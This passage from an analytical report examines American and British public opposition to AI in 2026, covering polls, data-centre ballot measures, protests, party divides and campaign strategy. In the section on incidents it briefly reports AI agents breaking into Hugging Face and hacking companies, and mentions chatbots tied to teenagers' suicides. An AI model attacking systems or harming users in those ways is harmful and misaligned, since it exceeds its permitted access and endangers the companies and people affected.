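Another common complaint is that AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought this of AI in the United States, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

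The interviews took place just over two weeks after Coxon's thread, so it is tempting to credit him with the result. But in February 63 per cent had already told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. Leaving them out gives

63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75 per cent

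of those with an opinion. The two questions are too different to form a trend, but they give no sign that this complaint grew after the summer's incidents and September's warnings.

People who say AI is moving "too fast" can mean several things. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between them. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver whose main concern was people losing their jobs, including him. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and added: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His answer could be classified as concern about jobs, fear of extinction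 or, in Witte's terms, low efficacy.

"Control" is ambiguous too. To Hinton, losing control means machines overriding humanity. But a majority of Americans told Pew Research Center (2025) that they want more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which could mean as little as being able to turn off a phone feature. Many respondents to a multi-country poll reported by GZERO Media (2026) came closer to Hinton's meaning, describing scenarios in which AI "takes control". The eight in ten who want human control probably include people with all of these worries, so the figure does not measure how many fear extinction.

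In its September survey, Quinnipiac University Poll asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents, while 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm. Loss of control was still more than a fringe concern, since a third of respondents put it first and many of the others may have worried about it nearly as much. Because both answers described harm to humanity, the results don't show whether people care more about large dangers or everyday ones, such as lost jobs and higher bills.

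These surveys ask mainly about society, work and daily life, so concern about harm to children is harder to measure from them. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that a growing number of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in education. In the message test described earlier, warnings about children came second to warnings about jobs. That result shows that concern for children can move people, but not how many of AI's current opponents object to it for that reason.

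### Distrust of the companies

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. In Pew's survey from earlier in the year, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. A larger share, 67 per cent, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it.

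Distrust can be a reason for opposing AI, but it also affects how people respond to every other reason. Someone who trusts a company may accept its promise that a data centre will not raise their bill or that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, while someone who doesn't will want a law or a ban. Distrust can also make people more likely to believe a researcher who resigns in protest, as Coxon did, and more suspicious of the same warning from a chief executive. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, traces much of the hostility to an older distrust of large technology companies, especially social media platforms (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Newsweek). If he is right, warnings about AI did not create the distrust that AI companies faced from the start.

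### Why use and worry rise together

Worry about AI has not faded in the United States as chatbots have spread, even though people often become less afraid of a technology once they have used it. Between 2024 and early 2026, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 to 49 per cent, according to Pew figures cited in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026). Yet 40 per cent of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society and only 16 per cent a positive one. The share who use AI daily for personal activities also grew, from 14 per cent in April 2025 to 21 per cent that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

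Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots (66 per cent), yet they are also the most likely to expect harm to society (48 per cent). Fewer than a quarter of people over 65 use chatbots, and only 37 per cent of people over 50 expect harm.

A much larger study points the other way. Between April and July 2026, Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, asked about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries how they felt about AI, how often they used it and whether they trusted it. Microsoft sells AI products and has an interest in the results. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries, though worry was high in the West. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in every country except the United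 States, Egypt and Palestine.

Frequent users generally trusted AI more and worried about it less, but 68 per cent of Americans who used AI every day still said they were worried, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Gallup calls this combination of heavy use and heavy worry in rich countries the "Paradox of the Worried West".

Arithmetic removes much of the paradox. Suppose that 30 per cent of a country uses AI daily and that half of those users are worried, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. Overall worry is then

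0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 60 = 57 per cent.

A few years later, half the country uses AI daily. Meanwhile something else, such as layoffs or bad news, has raised worry by eight points in both groups. Overall worry is now

0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 68 = 63 per cent.

Users are still ten points less worried than other people, and there are many more users than before, but overall worry has risen. Without the bad news, overall worry would have been 55 per cent. So even if using AI does calm people, this large increase in use would have lowered worry by only two points.

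It is also uncertain whether using AI makes people less worried about it. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that causality is the biggest unanswered question, because people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. An experiment could settle this by giving randomly chosen people free access and training for several months, then comparing their worry with everyone else's.

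Using AI may also make some people more worried. An office worker who thinks chatbots are useless has no reason to fear being replaced by one, but she may change her mind after watching one do half a day's work in a minute. An AI system that works perfectly can be bad news for the people whose work it does, unlike a nuclear power station, which reassures its neighbours by working perfectly. Gallup's measure of trust covers only whether AI gives accurate information, and someone can trust its answers while dreading its effect on society. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often feel both.

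People disagree about why Americans in particular are so gloomy about AI. Gault points out that AI insiders had told them repeatedly in recent months that the technology could end all life on Earth. But Gallup finished its interviews in July, so the warnings from Coxon and the other researchers in September can't explain its results, though earlier ones might. Canada, Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands also ranked near the top for worry, and their people see much of the same English-language news. These countries also have many office jobs that chatbots could take over, so fear of unemployment could explain the pattern just as well. Diego-Rosell suggests that general stress may affect answers about AI in some countries, which seems likely in Palestine.

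Given the Gallup results, the claim that familiarity cures fear is a poor forecast for a whole country, though it could still be true of individuals.

### Data centres and local costs

A data centre houses computers that store information and run online services, including AI. The computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which operators remove with fans, chillers or evaporating water. Residents therefore have reasons to object to a data centre whether or not it runs AI. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries about water, electricity, large sites, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. The arguments in favour are construction jobs, investment and property tax.

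The complaint about electricity has some basis in fact. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and northern Illinois, holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a later year. When planned data centres push up expected demand faster than companies can build power stations, the auction price rises, and electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost to data centres. That is roughly $140 for each of the approximately 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it.

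On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 and Illinois had seven. Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

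CNBC describes all the measures as restrictions, but Mills is more exact. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. People who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no, but opponents of data centres won whether they needed a yes or a no, so confusion or caution can't explain the results. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for data centres and other industrial developments. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts two exceptions.

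Citizens, not officials, introduced more than half of the measures in these towns (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026), so the votes took place where opponents were already organised. Mahoney's figure of 77 per cent of voters against development is therefore probably higher than a national referendum would have produced. Opposition was still strong nationally. In exit polls, large majorities of voters, and most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

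Organisers mostly describe complaints about money and fairness. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Mahoney also reports that companies are more likely to put data centres in communities of colour, and traces the current movement to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought pollution from Elon Musk's company xAI. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, Texas, said rural voters understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of almost $3.3 billion.

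*The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reports that environmental worry is growing too. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats in the AP-NORC poll gave environmental harm a higher priority than Republicans did, while Persily saw little partisan difference in how places voted on data centres.

A voter who wants to avoid these costs would gain more from a local ban in some cases than in others.

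| Objection | Who bears the cost | Would a ban in one town remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and lost land | Neighbours and the town | Yes |
| Water use | Everyone on the same supply | Mostly, unless the project moves nearby |
| Electricity bills | Everyone on the regional grid | Hardly |
| Lost jobs | Workers across the economy | No |
| Extinction | Everyone | No |

Voters repeatedly mention their utility bills to canvassers, but keeping a data centre out of one Ohio town barely affects those bills if the company builds it in the next county. People who vote for a ban because of their bills must either expect many other towns to do the same or be casting a protest vote. Someone worried about jobs or extinction could also vote for the ban as a protest. Unlike most extinction warnings, a local measure gives that person something specific to do about AI.

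Focus groups provide some evidence that the objections go beyond local problems such as noise and water use. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard participants call data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. When told that data centres also support GPS navigation and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well enough. Persily thinks that wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, though he warns against dismissing their practical objections as irrational.

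Polls give different pictures of how much the issue mattered to voters, depending on the question. CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but only 3 per cent in an NBC News poll called AI data centres the country's most important issue. In Cygnal's post-election polling, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. These results can all be right, because a voter can have many major factors but only one top issue. Reason, which calls the turn against data centres a "moral panic", argues that the 3 per cent figure understates voters' concern, because their main worry about data centres is electricity prices and some of them would have answered "cost of living".

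### Incidents that have already happened

Some opposition may come from harm that AI has already done, rather than from predictions or local costs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an actual case of AI systems attacking a company. Harm to individual users began earlier. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's death, and seven more lawsuits against the company followed that November.

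A lawsuit can also keep a subject in the news longer than a single warning, such as a researcher's resignation, because the complaint, published chat logs, hearings and perhaps a verdict each give reporters a new story about a named person. This could help explain why searches for "AI regulation" rose in the month of the Raine lawsuit but not after the extinction statement of 2023.

Quinnipiac's question about whether people fear human misuse or autonomous agents more is only loosely related to both kinds of incident. The poll's introduction mentions recent warnings about rogue agents, and the 33 per cent who feared agents more may have been thinking of Hugging Face, Coxon or a film. The lawsuits fit neither answer well, because a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself is not a criminal's tool and would be an odd example of an autonomous agent attacking humanity. Pollsters would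 learn more by asking people whether they had heard of a particular incident, what they thought had happened and whether it had changed their view.

Quinnipiac's measure of the harm people expect from AI in daily life did not rise after the Hugging Face break-in, but few people use the site, and the attack did no visible damage to their lives.

Incidents and predictions are also hard to separate because people use each to judge the other. The break-in made Hinton's warnings easier to believe, and the warnings made the break-in look like the start of something worse. Kasperson and colleagues would say the warnings raised the break-in's signal value. Without years of talk about AI escaping human control, newspapers might have covered it as an ordinary computer crime.

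### How to separate the causes

The reasons people give for their views and choices are a weak guide to the causes. In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Someone who opposes data centres may likewise cite electricity bills because that reason is respectable and easy to explain, even if a vaguer unease about AI came first. Conversely, someone with a private financial worry may talk about the future of humanity.

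Timing is better evidence, and it points to local grievances. According to Reason, data centres were hardly an issue in 2025. By November 2026, voters had rejected them almost everywhere they were on the ballot. In YouGov's polls, fear of extinction hardly changed between June 2025 and spring 2026. Ohio's deadlines for local measures fall at least about two months before an election, so campaigners there had almost certainly secured their places on the ballot before Coxon posted his thread on 8 September. His warning did not start the movement, though it may have won campaigners extra votes.

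Fear could still play a supporting role. A steady background worry can't by itself explain a sudden change, but it can affect how people react when a developer arrives. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the Newsweek panel that voters were angry less about one specific thing than about a world "spinning faster and less and less in their control". Persily said that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced such anxieties. Both are experienced observers, but neither offered measurements to support these claims.

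An experiment could provide one. Researchers would divide people at random into four groups and ask each whether it would vote to ban a local data centre. One group would read nothing, one an extinction warning, one a notice that the centre would raise electricity bills, and one both. Suppose that support for the ban was 50 per cent in the group that read nothing, 52 after the warning, 60 after the notice about bills and 70 after both. If the two messages worked independently, the last figure should have been about 62. The extra eight points,

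70 − 60 − 52 + 50 = 8,

would be the amount by which fear of extinction strengthened the other grievance. A survey that asked only for reasons would miss this, because most people in the last group would probably mention their bills. The study would need to be large, with about 4,900 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an eight-point effect of this kind.

A simpler experiment would describe the same building to everyone, with the same noise, water use and effect on bills, but tell some people it was for AI and others it was for video streaming or manufacturing. If people opposed the AI version no more than the others, local effects would be enough to explain the votes. If they opposed it much more, something about AI itself would be adding to the opposition. That could be fear for jobs or dislike of the companies rather than fear of extinction, so the researchers would also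 have to vary what they said the AI was for.

Outside the laboratory, researchers could compare neighbouring towns with different electricity suppliers. Coxon's warning reached every town at the same time, but data centres had raised bills more in some towns than in others. If opposition was strongest where bills had risen most, the bills probably contributed. If opposition rose equally everywhere after 8 September, the warning would be a more likely cause, provided nothing else reached every town that week.

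## From worry to protests, party positions and laws

In November 2026, residents could vote against a data centre they objected to, but people who worry about AI in general had nothing as specific to vote on. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 86 per cent of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, but Congress had passed none by early December. Most voters who want the standards don't choose candidates on that basis, and few of them have joined a protest. Company heads and politicians responded faster to the September warnings, since they heard about them directly and didn't have to wait for public opinion.

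### A majority that votes on other things

An open question is the best test of salience, because a list can remind people of problems they weren't thinking about. For its *Most Important Problem* table, Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's biggest problem. The category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1 per cent in both August and September 2026. Government led with 26 per cent, ahead of the cost of living (17) and immigration (9). The September interviews began on the 1st, a week before Coxon posted his thread, so the figure can't show whether his warning made AI a higher priority.

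Even a later wave could miss a small effect because Gallup rounds to whole numbers. A rise of about two million adults, from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, would not show in the table. Some worry about AI also falls under other categories, since someone who expects a chatbot to take their job may answer "unemployment".

AI ranked low in Europe too. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so many had doubts about it but didn't consider it urgent.

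A politician can safely ignore a large majority of this kind. Suppose one in a hundred of the 86 per cent who support safety standards would change their vote over the issue. A candidate who backs the standards gains 0.86 per cent of the electorate. If 10 per cent of voters oppose the standards and one in ten of those would change their vote, the candidate loses 1 per cent, which is a net loss even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than eight to one.

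Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public isn't paying attention. They expect this to favour the technology industry, which has set up political funds to help elect legislators who oppose regulation. But public inattention can help campaigners too. They also cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that historians credit with a specific policy change since 1945, and most such groups never had a mass following.

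Some observers doubt that people who do nothing about the risk of extinction really believe in it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that "nothing happened" after the September warnings. It cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them helpful.

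The economist Mancur Olson gave another explanation for this kind of inaction in 1965. If a campaign succeeds, everyone benefits, including people who stayed at home, and one more marcher hardly changes its chances. A person can therefore be sincerely afraid and still have little reason to march. But Olson's argument applies to every mass movement, and some have still drawn large crowds. On 12 June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand nuclear disarmament, so fear of a catastrophe that would kill nearly everyone can bring people out to protest. They made the simple demand that both superpowers stop building nuclear weapons, but the House of Representatives passed only a non-binding resolution, and the Senate rejected the idea.

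### How many people march

Protests about AI safety are tiny by that standard but growing. PauseAI, an international network that wants a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced systems, has organised many of them.

| Date | Place | Organisers | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, outside Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | 2 |
| 28 February 2026 | London, AI company offices | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 |
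| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce conference | Stop the AI Race | About 24 |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, outside OpenAI | Irreplaceable | About 24 |
| 21 November 2026 | London, Downing Street | PauseAI UK | About 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London, Downing Street | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

PauseAI (2026) called the February march the largest ever protest specifically about AI, but that has been a modest record. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, an announcement from October 2023, lists events in seven places in six countries. Yet by early 2025, PauseAI UK's biggest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people, according to *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026). Joseph Miller, who directs the group, wrote that its protests were doubling in size every seven months.

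The November march was about three times as large, as CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports. It's tempting to credit Coxon, but the group was growing before he resigned. Nearly nine months separate the two marches, so Miller's doubling time predicts

300 × 2^(8.7/7) ≈ 710 people.

A turnout of 1,000 beats that forecast. But Pull the Plug estimated the February crowd at 500, which would raise the forecast to about 1,180, more than the November turnout. Miller counted only half of the February marchers as PauseAI's, which would lower the forecast to about 355. He also warned against treating seven months as a precise figure, since turnout depends heavily on organisers' effort. These counts are too uncertain to establish whether the September warnings drew extra marchers.

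Sign-ups are better evidence of an effect. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and the warnings of extinction. Miller told Foot that "it has all completely changed". If at least 20,000 people joined, at most one in twenty of them can have been on the November march. Earlier in the year, Miller had estimated that about 100 people would reliably turn up when asked.

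In San Francisco, where many of the leading AI companies are based, the warnings had even less visible effect. Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen protesters at a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside Dreamforce nine days after Coxon's thread. The rally was on a Thursday morning, which probably reduced turnout.

Many of the marchers also came for reasons other than extinction. Pull the Plug campaigns against harms AI is already causing. PauseAI Global's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the February crowd, "We do not agree on everything," according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that the December march combined demands for state control of AI with objections to data centres' energy use.

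The October rally in San Francisco was part of a national walkout by Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded in August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that people rallied in 50 American cities and on college campuses. If every city had matched San Francisco, about 1,200 people would have taken part, though other rallies may have been bigger. One sign in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including a nurses' union and the Women's March, and quotes Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. The group was already a month old when Coxon posted his thread, so the thread can't have created it, but the warnings gave it recruiting material.

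### What company heads and politicians did in September 2026

AI company leaders responded to the warnings much faster than the public did. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued for controlling how fast AI systems become more capable. The heads of three competitors publicly endorsed it, according to SmarterArticles. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the first of Anthropic's commitments, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "the direction is correct".

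Only Altman's endorsement mentioned a specific commitment. Agreeing that everyone should go more slowly is easy for a company until it has to delay a product while a rival does not. Amodei's essay was also a plan to keep building, so it fell short of what campaigners wanted. In February PauseAI marched to company offices and asked chief executives to publicly support a pause. By November it was marching to Downing Street and asking for an international treaty, which suggests it did not expect voluntary pacing to be enough.

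In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems. Its penalties are modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. They announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon's thread, and unveiled it on 23 September. His warning therefore did not cause the bill, though it may have drawn attention to it. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends.

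President Trump rejected the warnings. When a reporter asked him on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any," and said he was worried about losing the AI race. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things he said would not happen, and he soon called the fears a hoax. He showed no sign of softening in October, when he was promoting "super intelligence" as a new name for AI.

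Of these responses, Amodei's essay is the most likely to have been caused by the warnings. He was answering a former employee and a current one, and he said he mostly agreed with Coxon. But in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had called for tools to pace development, so the idea was already popular inside the industry. Coxon may have determined the timing of the essay rather than Amodei's views.

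The publicity probably led to Trump's answer too, since reporters would have had less reason to ask him about extinction in an ordinary week. Coxon wanted governments to act, but one early result was that the president publicly opposed him. A politician who has called a danger a hoax will find it harder to start worrying about it than one who has said nothing, because he must first admit a mistake.

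### What followed the warnings of 2023

Governments also acted within months of the first wave of warnings, though they had already begun some of the work. On 24 April 2023, a week before Hinton's departure became news, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, which later became the AI Safety Institute. On 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six days before they signed the extinction statement. He announced the Bletchley Park summit on 7 June. The statement may have made the summit easier to justify, but Sunak had already heard the argument in private from three of its signatories.

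The European Union's AI Act is an even clearer case of a law that followed the warnings but did not originate in them. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties to the draft for companies that build general-purpose models, so the events of 2023 may have influenced parts of the law.

In the United States, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Reed also said Biden was already curious and concerned about AI, so nobody can say how much either Hinton's warning or the film contributed. The order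 was still in force a year after Hinton's warning, so it counts as a lasting change by this report's test. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, a bill that would have made developers of very large AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Hinton supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it after heavy lobbying by technology companies, then signed a milder law a year later.

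It is similarly hard to tell what a single campaign achieved. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter from more than 60 British politicians that criticised Google DeepMind for failing to keep its safety commitments. Miller points out that Google had not given the government's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did give it early access to the next version a couple of months after the letter. The letter may have prompted this, but Google might have done it anyway. About 20 volunteers were giving the group more than three hours a month. If the letter did work, very few people were responsible, and they succeeded by approaching politicians rather than by changing public opinion.

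### A widening gap between the parties

In 2023, Americans on the left and right were about equally worried that AI would end humanity, but by 2026 their levels of worry differed. The table puts YouGov's two results beside other polls that report each side separately. Results for the extinction questions are broken down by ideology, and the others by party.

| Poll | Answer | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
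|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, published September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

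Only the two extinction results can be compared over time, because the other questions differ. Concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and stayed almost level among conservatives. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the change among them would be about eight points, so the rise is almost certainly real. YouGov found independents in between on the seriousness of the risks, at 45 per cent.

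Political scientists would expect a gap to open once leaders disagree, because most people have little time to study an issue and take cues from politicians they already trust. Trump's attacks on the warnings would be one such cue for Republicans. But his attacks can't easily explain the rise among liberals, because YouGov may have finished its interviews before he made them. The industry's closeness to his administration is a more likely reason. The heads of several technology companies had prominent seats at his inauguration in January 2025, and people who dislike Trump may since have come to dislike those companies' products.

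Attitudes to government fit this explanation. In Pew's 2025 polling, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. The two sides could be equally uneasy about AI and still disagree about whether the government would handle it well. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, the gap may reverse.

A partisan split can prolong opposition. A party has permanent staff, donors and a reason to mention the issue at every election, so its supporters keep hearing about it after reporters stop covering it. But the split also makes national laws harder to pass. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since early 2010.

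Climate change shows both effects. In the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans gave Gallup similar answers about whether global warming had begun, but a decade later they were more than 30 points apart. Democrats kept the issue on their agenda, but Congress didn't pass a major climate law until 2022. That law passed without any Republican votes, through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. In 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to repeal much of it.

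AI has not yet split voters along party lines. More than half of Republicans say it is developing too fast, and conservatives are no less worried about human extinction than they were in 2023. Voters of both parties rejected data centres. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from Trump's budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Republicans who wanted to protect children or their states' powers voted with Democrats who distrusted the companies. Such alliances are easier to form over a particular harm than over extinction, about which the president has told his supporters what to think.

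### Will politicians organise the backlash?

*Artificial Debates*, a blog about AI and social science, predicts that an opportunistic political force will notice how unpopular AI is and build a professional movement around it, with the slogan "ban it" rather than "regulate it carefully". Many people who write about AI policy instead imagine a backlash as a wave of public anger that officials can calm with sensible rules.

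The writer gives three reasons. First, radical messages are easier to communicate than moderate ones, and social media has weakened the elites who used to condemn them. Second, many voters are already hostile and lack only a "vehicle" for that hostility. In a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, 97 per cent of the group researchers labelled Alarmed Populists and 83 per cent of those labelled Disengaged Traditionalists were concerned about AI. Together the two groups made up 45 per cent of the population. Third, nobody has made a convincing public case for AI, and if its builders say it may take people's jobs and could kill everyone, a populist can ask why they are building it.

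Extinction warnings make that last question much more powerful. A company that says its product is safe can argue with its critics, but even a politician with no technical knowledge can answer Anthropic by quoting one of its own research leaders, Hubinger.

The second reason is weaker. The writer says mobilisation will be "instant" once a movement gives these voters a way to act. Irreplaceable did so in October, with a simple demand and 18 partner organisations, and about two dozen people came to OpenAI's headquarters. People can be concerned without being willing to act, and the survey grouped them by their attitudes, not by how they vote. A famous politician might do better than a two-month-old group, but would also face the issue's low salience.

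The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the theory little support. Residents did much of the organising against data centres, and hardly anyone told Cygnal's pollsters that AI had decided their vote. Sanders had supplied the radical message, but he unveiled his bill only six weeks before the election and was not on the ballot. Trump, the country's most successful populist, sided with the industry.

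These results don't refute the prediction, which has no deadline. Candidates had chosen most of their themes before September, and ambitious politicians can now see that voters rejected data centres in both Republican and Democratic areas. West Germany's anti-nuclear movement also began with local campaigns, years before the Greens took it into parliament. Politicians may organise a national backlash against AI in the same way, by taking over a movement that residents started. The theory would then be right that politicians turn the anger into laws, but wrong that they are the first to organise it.

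The writer's own historical example, Prohibition, supports this version. Americans banned alcohol for thirteen years, although many of them liked it. The push for the ban came from the Anti-Saloon League, a pressure group founded in Ohio in 1893, rather than from an opportunistic politician. The League spent 25 years persuading a minority of voters to judge candidates of either party on alcohol alone, which was enough to frighten even legislators who drank.

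## Whether campaigners should rely on fear

The Anti-Saloon League taught Americans that selling alcohol was wrong, rather than asking them to weigh its benefits against its harms. In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that the public could come to see AI research as wrong too, and that this could slow the industry more than even very strict regulation would. Other people who fear extinction from AI want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. Critics of both approaches think campaigners are frightening the public into supporting bad laws.

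### Making AI research shameful

According to Miller, people limit harm by treating whatever causes it as evil and shunning those involved. Novels and films from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator* have already made the public fear thinking machines, so a vivid failure of an ordinary AI system could start a backlash. He expected the triggers to be mass unemployment, sexual uses such as chatbots modelled on real people, and violence such as hacked cars or assassination drones. Lawyers and programmers who lost their jobs would have the education and time to organise.

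The backlash would then deprive AI companies of researchers, investors and suppliers. Researchers would leave a field that made their families ashamed of them, and investors would avoid AI as many already avoid tobacco. Suppliers, from chip makers to landlords, would fear guilt by association. Governments would find it easier to pass laws, and ordinary people would help enforce them by reporting violators. Miller took no position in his essay on whether this would be good, but said he would probably go on to recommend it as a strategy.

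He cites the bans on chemical weapons after the First World War and on human cloning after the 1990s as examples of stigma leading to law, and calls them fairly easy to achieve. But chemical weapons were hard to ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only their use, Italy used them in Ethiopia a decade later, and a treaty against possessing them came into force only in 1997. Human cloning was easier to ban, but hardly anyone stood to profit from it.

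Readers of Miller's essay pointed out that AI is different in this respect. One compared it to a nuclear weapon that produces gold until it gets too large, which gives companies a strong reason to keep building. Another expected at least one country to pursue advanced AI for national security, in which case stigma elsewhere might only move the research there.

A reader who shared Miller's fears raised a more damaging objection. The reader argued that the outrage would probably be about misuse of ordinary AI, while most of the danger lies in more capable future systems. Angry voters might get a ban on sexual chatbots without restricting the training of those systems. The reader also doubted that outrage would produce measures drastic enough, or coordinated between enough countries, to make a difference. Miller replied that a few million influential and committed people would be enough, but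 accepted that global coordination was an open question. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) also criticise the choice of target. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, they argue that the term "AI" does not refer to any one thing, and that protesting against it as if it did reinforces the companies' hype and power.

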